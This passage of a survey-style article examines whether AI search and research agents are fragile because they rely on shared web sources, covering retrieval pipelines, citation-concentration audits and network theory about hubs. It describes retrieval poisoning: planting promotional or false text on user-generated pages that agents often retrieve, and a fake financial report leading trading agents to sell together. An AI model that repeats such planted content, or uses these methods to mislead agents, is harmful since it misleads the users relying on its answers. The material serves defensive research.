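# Shared information sources as a systemic weakness of AI agents

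## How AI agents find information, and the argument that shared sources make them fragile

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in several steps with little human supervision. A large language model is a system that learns from huge amounts of text how to produce text. Many agents search the web. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity do so to answer everyday questions. "Deep research" agents run dozens of searches on one question, then write a long report with citations. People ask these systems about investments, illnesses and restaurants, and some agents act on what they find without a person reading it first.

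AI agents come from competing companies but all search the same web. If many of them depend on the same few sources, someone who corrupts one of those sources could mislead many agents at once. This worry resembles a well-known claim that networks with a few unusually well-connected points withstand random failures well but are vulnerable to deliberate attacks on those points. Whether the comparison holds depends first on how agents get their information.

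*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) distinguishes training, in which a model learns from a large body of text before release, from retrieval, in which a system fetches outside text while writing an answer. The two bodies of text can differ a good deal. The argument about shared sources concerns retrieval, where a page edited today can affect an answer without anyone retraining the model.

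### One question, from search to answer

In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a biotech researcher asks ChatGPT for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein on the surface of some immune cells. ChatGPT rewrites the question as a search query, such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and sends it to a search provider. After processing the first results, it may send narrower queries to other providers, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names an experimental antibody against CCR8. Google's *AI features and your website* describes the same technique, which turns one question into several related searches across subtopics, and calls it "query fan-out". The user does not write these queries, and they can differ from one run to the next, so an outsider trying to influence the answer cannot know them in advance.

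Each query goes to a search index, a stored and regularly updated representation of a large part of the web. The search system returns candidate pages, and a further component may rank them again. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which this second ranking scores pages for relevance and credibility. Some systems then give the model only the short snippet that accompanies a search result, while others give it a few selected passages or the full text. OpenAI's developer tools also let its reasoning models open a page and search within it.

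The model then writes an answer and attaches citations. Google's documentation gives the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. The system returns the answer, the two queries it ran, the two websites it used (Al Jazeera and UEFA) and a record that links each sentence to the websites supporting it. However, citations are an incomplete record of what went into an answer. OpenAI tells developers that a model often consults more pages than it cites, and a page can also be cited while contributing little to the text. Researchers who study agents' sources by counting citations therefore see only the last stage of the process.

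Deep-research agents repeat this cycle many times. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes systems in which a coordinating agent plans the research and assigns parts of it to other agents. Those agents search, save what they find in a local store, and use it to guide further searches before the system writes a report.

An agent's information diet is the set of sources it retrieves, weighted by how often it retrieves them. Developers can change that diet directly. OpenAI's search tool accepts a list of up to 100 permitted or blocked sites, and OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide permits PubMed, the World Health Organization and several US health agencies while blocking Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. If a developer sets no list, the diet depends on the search queries, index and ranking.

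### Pages, sites and indexes

Two agents can rely on the same page, site or search index, and different people can influence what they read in each case.

A page is a single document, such as one Reddit thread about cancelling a subscription. If two agents both retrieve that thread, anyone who can post a comment in it has a chance of influencing both. Zhang and colleagues measure dependence at this level with a quantity they call recurrence. Take a set Q of related questions. The recurrence of a page u for an agent A is the fraction of those questions for which A retrieves u:

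recurrence of u = (number of questions in Q for which A retrieves u) ÷ (number of questions in Q)

A page that an agent retrieves for eight out of ten questions about antivirus software has a recurrence of 0.8. A source's reach is the share of answers, across a whole population of agents, for which the agents retrieve it.

A site is all the pages under one operator, such as Reddit or Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues count citations by site. Two agents may both rely heavily on Reddit but never retrieve the same thread, so a single planted comment would reach at most one of them. A change in Reddit's moderation or a campaign of posts across the site could still affect both.

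An agent can find only pages that are in its search index, which is the part of the system outsiders have the most trouble seeing. In June 2026 Microsoft announced Web IQ, a search service for AI agents. Microsoft's *Grounding at scale* states that the company's retrieval infrastructure already powers most of the world's major AI assistants, including its own Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. This suggests that many assistants share one index, but the analytics vendor Peec describes a more mixed supply for ChatGPT. It says ChatGPT uses OpenAI's own index and at least eight outside providers, among them Web IQ and firms that copy results from Google. ChatGPT's answers thus depend in part on Google's ranking, although Google makes a competing product. The mix also varies between users. Search Engine Journal reports an analysis by the consultancy Resoneo in which free accounts drew mostly on OpenAI's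 index, and paid accounts in "thinking" mode drew mostly on copied Google results.

Sharing at one level is a poor predictor of sharing at another. Two agents can search the same index and get different pages because they write different queries, or search separate indexes and get the same Wikipedia article.

### Retrieval poisoning and generative engine optimization

Retrieval poisoning means placing false or manipulative text where a retrieval system will fetch it, so that the model repeats it in its answer. Much of the earlier research assumed an attacker who could write directly into a closed collection of documents, whereas Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues study people who only post on public websites.

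Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve, summarize or cite it. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, calls it "the chatbot version of SEO" (search engine optimization). Firms sell GEO as ordinary marketing, but a poisoner can use the same techniques, and the two uses differ mainly in whether the content is honest.

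### The argument in six premises

Several groups have published parts of the argument that shared sources make agents fragile. Zhang and colleagues write of a "structural bottleneck" in deep-research agents, which search widely and yet often end up relying on a small number of pages. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, start from the observation that what an agent produces depends heavily on what it retrieves. They warn that people who rely on agents with overlapping training data and similar objectives may end up with "monocultures" of knowledge, in which the same ways of gathering and weighing evidence prevail everywhere. Put together and completed, the argument runs as follows:

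1. Retrieval is concentrated, and different agents share the same sources.
2. Networks dominated by hubs survive random failures but break when someone attacks the hubs.
3. Agents' dependence on sources resembles such a network in the respects that matter.
4. Corrupting a heavily used source changes many answers.
5. Corrupting such a source costs an attacker less than gaining the same reach elsewhere.
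6. The resulting errors coincide, and they do harm that scattered errors would not.

The conclusion is that the population of agents is systemically fragile, meaning that one attack can make many agents fail together and do more harm than the same number of separate failures would. The proposed remedy is to diversify by spreading the agents' reliance over more sources.

Premises 1, 4 and 5 are empirical, and researchers can test them by recording what agents retrieve, planting content in controlled settings, and comparing the resources different attacks require. Premise 2 is theoretical and comes from mathematical models of networks, though researchers can also check it by deleting nodes from a map of a real network. Premise 3 is a theoretical judgement that two kinds of dependence are similar enough for a result about one to apply to the other. Premise 6 is partly empirical and partly theoretical.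 Researchers can measure whether errors coincide, but the claim that coinciding errors are worse needs an explanation of how they cause harm.

Premise 1 requires two separate properties: concentration, meaning that each agent relies on a few sources, and overlap, meaning that different agents rely on the same sources. If ten assistants each took most of their information from twenty sites, but no two shared a site, each assistant's sources would be highly concentrated, yet an attacker who corrupted one site would reach only one assistant. A study may also find that agents rely heavily on the same sites without showing that they read the same pages. This matters because an attacker with an ordinary account usually edits pages.

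The network claim in premise 2 is about hubs, the nodes in a network that have far more links than most. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes the internet as "scale-free", meaning that a few nodes have many connections and most have only a few. In a network of 1,000 nodes with ten hubs, a random failure hits a hub once in a hundred times and otherwise removes a node on which little depends. An attacker who knows the network targets the hubs. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, calls this pattern "asymmetric resilience" and cites a 2003 article by the network scientists Albert-László Barabási and Eric Bonabeau.

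To apply this to agents, one can treat each answer and each source as a node, and link an answer to every source an agent retrieved for it. The hubs are then the sources retrieved for the most answers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly describes many agents' dependence on a few underlying models, which it treats as "critical nodes". An AI service that visits websites on its users' behalf can itself become a hub, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* points out. This network is easy to draw, but premise 3 requires more than that. In the standard network result, a node fails by disappearing, and the network breaks when it splits into pieces with no path between them. A poisoned page stays in use, and the attack can work even if the agents that read the page have no path to one another.

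Whether corruption changes many answers, as premise 4 holds, depends on two quantities. One is reach. The other is uptake, the probability that planted content appears in the answer once an agent has retrieved it. Suppose an attacker invents a product name that appears nowhere else, so that an answer can mention it only after the agent has retrieved the planted text. Then:

share of answers that mention the product = reach × uptake

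As a hypothetical example, if agents retrieve a page containing a planted claim for 40 of every 100 answers and repeat the claim in half of those, 20 answers will contain it. The attack works only if agents both retrieve the page and repeat what the attacker added. Experiments with planted content test how often each happens. For example, Zhang and colleagues add a short promotional text to a frequently retrieved page and look for it in the agents' reports.

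Premise 5 compares the effort of manipulating a heavily used source with the effort of reaching many answers another way. An attacker could instead build a new website and push it up the rankings, or plant text on many little-used pages. Heavy use might make a source easier to exploit, because one comment reaches many answers, but it might also bring moderators and rival editors who remove the comment. The most worrying cases fall into what Liu and colleagues call the "citation-governance gap", in which an AI system repeatedly cites a site while a separate company with low barriers for new accounts controls who may publish there. The gap is widest for user-generated content, meaning pages to which ordinary account holders can add text. Official sites and peer-reviewed journals can also be hubs, but a stranger cannot simply post on them.

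The usual illustration of premise 6 comes from finance. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* describes a scenario in which a fake financial report leads many trading agents to sell at once. An agent that sold by mistake on its own would find buyers among the others, but many agents selling together could start a crash. Checking a doubtful answer with a second agent would also help little if that agent had read the same corrupted page. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail together, but adds that evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited.

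The argument weakens in different ways depending on which premise fails. Without premises 2 and 3, the other four would still show that an attacker can mislead many agents cheaply and with serious effects. The network comparison adds the prediction that the same population should cope well with errors in randomly chosen sources. If that is right, an operator could learn little about how agents behave under attack from a good record in ordinary use. Without premise 5, the population would still be fragile, but fewer attackers could afford to exploit it. Without premise 6, there might be many wrong answers, each harming its own user, but no systemic failure.

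If the conclusion is right, agents should diversify their sources, and Zhang and colleagues call for agents that both diversify and verify the web sources they use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises that systems of cooperating agents should stop when a hub becomes dominant or when agents repeatedly depend on one source. However, the case for diversification depends on two assumptions that are not among the six premises. The additional sources must be hard enough to corrupt that an attacker cannot simply switch to them, and good enough that agents do not lose more accuracy in ordinary use than they gain in safety.

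## How concentrated AI systems' sources are, and how far systems share them

Premise 1 is that retrieval is concentrated and that different agents share the same sources. Most of the evidence comes from citation audits, in which researchers put a list of questions to several AI systems and count the sites that the answers cite. The audits' conclusions differ, but so do the systems, questions and measures they used. Even on the same data, the common measures can move in opposite directions.

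### Four measures and how they disagree

An auditor counts the citations each site received and divides each count by the total number of citations to get the site's share. The top-k share is the combined share of the k most cited sites, so a top-20 share of 50% means the twenty most cited sites received half of all citations.

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, compares sites with one another. Take U sites, where site i received xᵢ citations and the mean is x̄ citations per site. Then:

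G = (1 ÷ 2U²x̄) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

This is the average difference in citations between two sites, divided by twice the mean number of citations per site. It is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site out of many receives nearly all of them.

The Herfindahl index, H, is the sum of the squares of each site's share of citations. It equals the probability that two citations picked at random (with replacement) are to the same site. Its inverse, 1 ÷ H, is the effective number of sites, which is the number of equally cited sites that would give the same H.

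Suppose a system cites ten sites ten times each. It then starts citing 100 more sites once each, while still citing the first ten as often as before.

| Measure | Ten sites cited 10 times each | The same ten, plus 100 sites cited once each |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 10% | 5% |
| Top-10 share | 100% | 50% |
| Herfindahl index | 0.1 | 0.0275 |
| Effective number of sites | 10 | about 36 |
| Gini index | 0 | 0.41 |

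The system has become less concentrated by every measure except the Gini index. The Gini index rises because it now includes the 100 new sites, each of which has far fewer citations than the original ten. It excluded these sites before the change because they had no citations.

An attacker who corrupts one of the ten large sites now reaches one citation in twenty instead of one in ten. The top shares and the effective number are therefore better measures for premise 1 than the Gini index. Some versions of the Herfindahl index have the same problem as the Gini. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), which studies the websites that households reach from ChatGPT and Google, uses a normalized version that is 0 whenever all observed sites have equal shares. In the example above, that version rises from 0 to about 0.02.

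The Gini index and the top-20 share also disagree in real data. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from people's conversations with OpenAI, Google and Perplexity search models on a public comparison site between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets. Among those, Perplexity's models had a higher Gini index than Google's (0.77 against 0.69) but a lower top-20 share (28.5% against 31.9%). Perplexity cited 1,430 different outlets and Google 881, and many of Perplexity's extra outlets received only one or two citations. OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures, with a Gini index of 0.83 and a top-20 share of 67.3%. Reuters alone received 22.8% of their news citations.

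Most auditors measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. Its values look low to anyone used to percentages. Two top-20 lists with ten sites in common share half their sites, but their Jaccard index is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. The index also falls when the lists differ in length. If one system cites five sites and another cites the same five and 45 more, the index is only 0.1, although the second system cites every site the first does.

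### Concentration in the audits

Liu and colleagues compared the most systems. In March 2026 they asked ten consumer platforms 120 questions, about half in Chinese and half in English. Four of the platforms serve mainly the English-language web (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) and six the Chinese-language web (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao). The questions were divided equally among product recommendations, technical facts, recent news, and other people's experiences or opinions. The answers contained 17,211 citations of 6,356 sites.

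The top-20 share ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu. The most cited site received 20.0% of citations on Wenxin, 13.6% on Doubao and 10.1% on Qwen. Its share was lower on Perplexity (3.7%, YouTube), ChatGPT (3.2%, Wikipedia) and DeepSeek (3.1%, the shopping sites Taobao and Tmall).

Mixing different kinds of questions might hide or create concentration, so Liu and colleagues also measured each kind separately. The median top-20 share was 46.8% for product questions, 45.2% for experience and opinion, 41.5% for technical questions and 30.7% for news. These figures are probably too high because each category has only 30 questions, and twenty sites can account for a large part of a small set of citations even when a system has no strong tendency to cite particular sites.

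Wikipedia's 3.2% share of ChatGPT's citations understates how many answers it reaches, and so how much an attacker could gain from it, because one answer contains many citations. ChatGPT gave 12.6 citations per question, so Wikipedia received about 48 citations over the 120 questions. If no answer cited Wikipedia twice, 40% of the answers cited it. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted answers directly, running 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics, through several systems. OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, with web search switched on, cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries, ranging from 35% for business to 74% for music. Such counts measure reach more closely than citation shares do, but they cover whole sites and include only the sources that a system cited.

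A second audit, with a different design, also found that Baidu's sources were concentrated. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) took 500 real English search queries, translated them into Chinese, and submitted both versions to Baidu and Google in June and July 2026. They recorded which sites appeared in the AI-written overviews above the search results. For Chinese queries, Baidu's overviews had a Gini index of 0.895, and the leading site accounted for 27.1% of appearances. Google's overviews had a Gini index of 0.500 in Chinese and 0.462 in English, and the leading site accounted for 6.6% and 5.5% of appearances, respectively. The 27.1% understates how much Baidu relies on its own sites, because Li and colleagues counted Baidu's encyclopedia, question-and-answer service and publishing platform as separate sites, and all three were among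 the most frequent.

Two audits of Western products found moderately high Gini values. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The Gini index for the four engines combined was 0.68. However, the 25 most cited sites received only 23.8% of the citations, and 59.1% of all the sites appeared just once, so much of the inequality comes from the many rarely cited sites, as in the worked example. Wikipedia led with about 3.6% of all citations. Government sites received a third of the citations that went to the top 25.

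Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, found a higher mean of 0.715 for ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity. They used German-language questions of interest to Swiss marketers, grouped into four "campaigns" on telecommunications, property sales, sporting goods and consumer electronics. Each campaign had only eight questions, which the team repeated on most days for about six weeks, so a site that suited one question could be cited every day. The figure therefore measures how concentrated the sources are for a few fixed questions. That is useful to a company tracking its own market, but it is weaker evidence of how a system behaves across the full range of questions people ask.

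*Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is one of the few audits that report the effective number of sites. Across 15 commercial questions about software for tracking visibility in AI search, the four engines had effective numbers between 42.5 and 60.6, so even on one narrow subject, each spread its citations about as widely as if it had drawn equally on that many sites. The sample is tiny and the author works for a firm that sells such tracking, so the figures give only a rough sense of scale.

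| Audit | Systems and questions | Gini index | Other measure of concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 platforms, 120 questions | – | top-20 share 20.5–70.8% |
| Yang | 3 providers, news citations only | 0.69–0.83 | top-20 share 28.5–67.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Baidu and Google overviews, 500 questions | 0.462–0.895 | top-1 share 5.5–27.1% |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | 4 engines, 712 questions | 0.492–0.648 by engine, 0.68 together | top-25 share 23.8% |
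| Schulte and colleagues | 4 engines, 32 repeated questions | 0.671–0.782 by engine, mean 0.715 | – |
| Tannenbaum | 4 engines, 15 questions | – | effective number 42.5–60.6 |

The Gini values in different rows are not directly comparable. In an audit with few citations, most sites appear only once, which makes them look more equal than they would in a larger sample. This may partly explain why Allaham and Diakopoulos found a higher value for the four engines together than for any one of them.

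### Whether AI search is more concentrated than ordinary search

The largest comparison of AI and traditional search engines suggests that AI search draws on a less concentrated set of sites, contrary to a common worry that it narrows the web. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, drawn mostly from trending topics in the United States and questions related to them. All six AI systems had a lower Gini index, a measure of concentration, than both traditional engines. The AI systems also favoured less popular sites, and 37% of all the sites in the study appeared only in AI results.

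That difference was statistically significant for only three of the six systems (Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT), and for ChatGPT only in comparison with Google. Grok gave no web source in 82% of its answers and Gemini gave none in 38%, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues suspect that these low citation counts contributed to the result. The AI systems also cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the traditional search engines listed 10.3. Although the AI systems spread their citations over more of the web across all questions, a user who receives a corrupted page has fewer other sources in the same answer to compare it with.

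In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems in September 2025. On average, 53% of the sites that Google's AI Overviews used as sources were missing from the top ten ordinary results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. Among the sites in the ordinary results, 38% were in the thousand most visited on the web, compared with 34% for AI Overviews and 35% for GPT-4o when it could choose whether to search.

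Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found the opposite for the same Google product. They ran 24,000 searches and collected 2.8 million results from 243 countries in 2024 and 2025. AI Overviews linked significantly more often than ordinary results to the thousand most visited sites, and significantly less often to lower-ranked sites. The two studies used different queries and very different sets of countries, which could explain the conflict. The gap Kirsten and colleagues measured was also only four percentage points, so a different mix of questions might reverse it.

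The comparison with ordinary search matters less for premise 1 than for publishers. Popularity is different from concentration, since a system could rely on a handful of obscure sites. A system can also be less concentrated than Google and still be concentrated enough to attack. Huang and colleagues found Wikipedia on the first page of Google's ordinary results for 81% of queries, compared with 49% for GPT-4o-mini and 28% for AI Overviews. By that measure, a few sites were already hard to avoid before AI systems, which rely on Wikipedia somewhat less than Google's ordinary results do.

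### How far different systems cite the same sites

The evidence for overlap, the other property that premise 1 requires, is weaker than the evidence for concentration.

Liu and colleagues compared the top-20 lists of every pair of their ten platforms and found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.201, which corresponds to between six and seven shared sites. For top-50 lists, the mean was 0.161. Some pairs overlapped much more. Google AI and Grok, for example, shared eight of their top ten sites, and both cited Reddit most. Pairs of one Chinese and one English platform overlapped less on average, because the Chinese platforms rarely cited the leading English-language sites, apart from technical ones such as GitHub.

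A site's total number of citations is a poor guide to how many systems depend on it. In the same data, Reddit had 572 citations from four platforms and YouTube had 497 from three. Baijiahao, a publishing platform owned by Baidu, had 290, all from Wenxin. The Chinese shopping-advice site SMZDM had 268, but from all ten platforms. Someone targeting one company's users would learn most from the citation totals, while someone targeting the whole population would learn most from the number of platforms citing each site.

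Part of the separation comes from platforms citing their parent companies' sites. Liu and colleagues compared the share of citations each platform gave to its parent company's sites with the share other platforms gave them. Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites of its owner, Baidu, 13.7 times their share on the other platforms. Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, 13.5 times as much as the others, and Yuanbao gave 14.2% to Tencent's, 6.3 times as much. It is unclear from the audit whether the companies rank their own sites higher or have better access to them. Either way, the practice makes each system's sources more concentrated and less like its rivals', so a corrupted Baidu site would mostly affect Baidu's users.

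The English-language systems also differ in which sources they use most. Huang and colleagues compared lists of the top 100 sources and found an overlap of 0.68 between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results, but only 0.24 between AI Overviews and GPT-4o-mini with search. Social media and forums supplied 8.5% of the citations in AI Overviews and 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. In Yang's data, models from the same company cited news outlets in similar proportions, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.99 (1 means identical proportions). Between models from different companies, the similarities ranged from 0.11 to 0.58.

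Overlap shrinks further when researchers compare answers to a single question. Tannenbaum put the same commercial questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity on one day in June 2026. The mean overlap between two engines was 0.0265 for sites and 0.0079 for pages, and in 84.9% of comparisons the two engines cited no page in common. On the ten questions that all four engines answered with citations, no two engines shared a page among the first five each cited. ChatGPT and Google had no page in common on any of the 11 questions where both gave citations, even though ChatGPT draws partly on copied Google results. If this holds for other subjects, sharing an index does little to make two systems cite the same pages.

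These figures need a baseline because an AI system's sources vary even when the question stays the same. When Schulte and colleagues repeatedly asked an engine the same question within 24 hours, the sources in two of its answers had a mean overlap of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the campaign. Tannenbaum found a similar overlap, about 0.33, for pages from one day to the next. That is still about 42 times the overlap between different engines, so random variation explains little of the difference between companies.

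The same AI product may draw on different sources in different versions. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (Zhen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the web and mobile versions of Doubao, DeepSeek, Yuanbao and Qwen on 614 queries. Only about half of the cited sites were the same in both versions.

Liu and colleagues' 0.201 and Tannenbaum's 0.0265 are compatible because they measure different things. The first compares the sites that systems cite most often over a whole set of questions, and the second compares the sites they cite for one question. Two systems can both cite Wikipedia, Reddit and YouTube often, but for different questions. An attacker who could affect everything on one of those sites would benefit from the systems' shared reliance on it. But an attacker who wants every assistant to recommend a particular product has to influence the answers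 to particular questions, for which the systems mostly read, or at least cite, different sites.

### From citations to what systems retrieve

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the difference between the pages a model reads and the pages it cites. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the pages that 11 search models visited with the pages they cited, using about 14,000 logged answers from the spring of 2025. Perplexity's models visited a median of ten pages and cited five. Gemini visited a median of four and gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. GPT-4o's logs listed almost exactly the pages it cited, which Strauss and colleagues attribute to OpenAI removing the others from the log. A provider's log may therefore not include every page a model read.

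Tannenbaum expresses the probability that an answer cites a page as the probability that the page reaches the system's citation process multiplied by the probability that the system then cites it. Citation counts reflect only this product, so they can hide shared retrieval. If two systems retrieved the same twenty pages and each cited five at random, they would have an average of 1.25 citations in common, and an auditor would conclude that they used largely different sources. Yet an attacker who planted text on one of the twenty pages would have reached both systems. Overlap in retrieval could therefore be higher than the audits suggest, though Tannenbaum's figures are so low that selective citation would have to be extreme to explain them alone.

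Citations can also exaggerate a source's influence. Zhen and colleagues found that nearly 40% of citations contributed nothing to the body of the answer. For *Ask Again* (2026), Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer collected 60,000 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to questions that call for a list, such as the best board games. Repeated answers that shared more sites were only slightly more alike. When two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists scored 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the same items in the same order, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT answers in general. Conversely, Li and colleagues found that overviews from Baidu and Google often had similar meanings although the sites behind them barely overlapped. Separate sites can carry the same facts, or the same mistake, so different citations do not guarantee independent information.

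#### Sites and pages

Nearly all the audits count citations by site, which reveals little about how often any single page is cited. The 26,266 sources that Allaham and Diakopoulos collected were separate pages on 7,675 sites. In Tannenbaum's data, 589 citations led to 528 different pages, so hardly any page was cited in more than one answer. When 49% of answers cite Wikipedia, the citations are spread over many articles. Site-level figures are therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that an editor of one page can influence, and the actual share will usually be far lower. Closely related questions are the exception. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that deep-research agents do return to the same pages when answering them, as described in a later section.

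#### Test questions and real traffic

Liu and colleagues wrote their own questions because AI companies do not publish their query logs, and they do not claim that the mix matches real use. The mix affects the results, because top-20 shares in their data were about 1.5 times as high for product questions as for news questions. Yang's conversations came from real users, but those users had gone to a website for comparing AI models.

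The audits also give each system the same weight, or weight it by how many citations it produces. Grok supplied 36% of all the citations that Liu and colleagues collected, because it cited over 50 pages per question. A real population of agents would depend on how much people use each system:

reach across the population = sum over systems of (system's share of all answers × source's reach within that system)

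If most agents run on a few companies' systems, low overlap between those companies' sources offers only limited protection. Suppose one system writes 60% of all answers and uses a certain site for 40% of them. That site is then used in 24% of all answers, even if no other system uses it. But some answers involve no retrieval. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports that most answers to free, logged-out ChatGPT users were written without search.

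The same article shows that the most-cited sites can change quickly. Government health, research and regulatory sites rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explanatory sites fell. Citations of Reddit have also fallen, as a later section discusses. An audit from early 2025 may still describe how concentrated citations are, but its list of top sites is out of date.

#### Autonomous agents

Almost everything above concerns consumer products that answer one question at a time. An agent that researches a topic over dozens of searches, or makes a purchase, might use a wider range of sources or keep returning to the pages it found first. To find out, researchers would need logs of what such agents retrieve.

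*How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) recorded 36 runs of research agents on 12 October 2026, 18 of OpenAI's agent and 18 of Anthropic's. OpenAI's agent issued 247 search queries, received 1,777 source records and gave 313 citations in its reports. Anthropic's issued 203 queries, received 1,890 records and gave 961 citations. The same page could appear in more than one record. Both agents received about 100 records per run, but Anthropic's gave about three times as many citations, so the citation counts don't show how much material each agent received.

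Researchers can also collect such logs themselves from open-source agents. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) used GPT Researcher, which records the address and time of every page visit. That privacy study examined what someone watching an agent's network traffic could infer about its user, but researchers could use the same records to calculate top shares, effective numbers and overlap for retrieval directly. Thirty-six runs are too few to describe a population, but collecting several thousand would require money and time more than a new method.

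### How far premise 1 holds

Premise 1's claim about concentration holds for sites, but to very different degrees across systems. Baidu's systems depend heavily on a few sites, most of them Baidu's own. In Liu and colleagues' data, ChatGPT, Perplexity and DeepSeek give no single site more than about 4% of their citations, and many of their citations go to rarely cited sites. But when each answer has a dozen citations, a site with only 3% of all citations can appear in a third of answers, so Wikipedia qualifies as a hub for several systems. Whether AI search is more or less concentrated than ordinary search is still disputed, but premise 1 does not depend on this.

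The evidence that systems share sources is much weaker. Systems from the same company share many sources, as do repeated runs of one system. Systems from different companies share only a minority of the sites they cite most, Chinese and English systems share even fewer, and the one study that compared pages for the same question found almost no overlap. Citation counts may understate the overlap in what systems retrieve, but no published audit of the kind described here shows competing systems converging on the same pages.

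Premise 1 is therefore most plausible when narrowed to the claim that many answers depend on a few large sites within one company's system and, to a lesser extent, across systems that serve the same language. The premise is weakest where agents from several companies would have to use the same page, which is also where one planted comment would do the most damage. It is largely untested for autonomous agents.

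## What network theory shows about hubs, and tests on networks of AI agents

Premise 2 is that networks dominated by hubs survive random failures but break when someone attacks the hubs. Physicists proposed this around 2000, based on simulations, a short mathematical argument and tests that deleted nodes from maps of the Internet and the web. Engineers and statisticians have since disputed how widely it applies. In 2026, two groups ran related tests on networks of AI agents.

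### Degree and the giant component

A node's degree, k, is the number of links it has. The degree distribution, P(k), gives the share of nodes with each degree. In a random network, every pair of nodes has the same small chance of a link, and the degrees follow a Poisson distribution, which stays close to the mean. If the mean is 4, about 98% of nodes have eight links or fewer, and a node with 20 links almost never occurs. In a scale-free network, the degrees follow a power law:

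P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

With γ = 2.5, nodes with 100 links are about 316 times as rare as nodes with ten. This distribution declines more slowly than the Poisson distribution, so a large network of this kind contains a few nodes with thousands of links. Statisticians call such distributions heavy-tailed.

The giant component is a set of nodes, all connected to one another by paths, that makes up a substantial share of the network. To measure damage, researchers delete nodes and their links, then count how many of the remaining nodes still belong to the largest connected set. *The structure and function of complex networks* calls this perhaps the simplest of several indicators of resilience. The threshold, f_c, is the fraction of nodes that must be removed to break the giant component into small pieces.

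### Removing nodes at random and by degree

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, so each node had four links on average. One was a random network. They grew the other one node at a time, making each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, which produces a power-law distribution of links per node. They then removed nodes either at random, to imitate failures, or starting with the most connected, to imitate an attack.

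They first measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between two nodes. In the scale-free network, this average stayed the same after they removed 5% of the nodes at random, but doubled after they removed the 5% with the most links. When they removed the most-linked nodes first, the network broke apart after losing about 18% of its nodes. Under random removal, it had no clear breaking point and shrank slowly as single nodes dropped off.

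Albert and colleagues repeated the tests on maps of two real networks. The Internet map had 6,209 nodes, each an "autonomous system", or network run by one operator, such as an Internet provider. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes left the path length unchanged, while removing the most connected 2.5% more than tripled it. Removing about 3% in this targeted way broke the network into small, disconnected pieces. The web map had 325,729 pages joined by hyperlinks, and it broke up when an attack had removed 6.7% of them. That attack removed the pages with the most outgoing links, but a heavily used source is more like a page with many incoming links.

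### The threshold for random failures

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, explained the tolerance of random failures with a formula. It starts from a simple condition. A network holds together if someone who follows a link to a node can usually leave by a different link. The node at the end of a link is not a typical node, because a node with 100 links is 100 times as likely to be there as a node with one. The mean degree of nodes reached in this way is:

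κ = ⟨k²⟩ ÷ ⟨k⟩

Here ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The link just followed is one of the node's links, so a giant component exists only if κ is greater than 2. The argument applies when the links are random apart from the degrees and short loops are rare.

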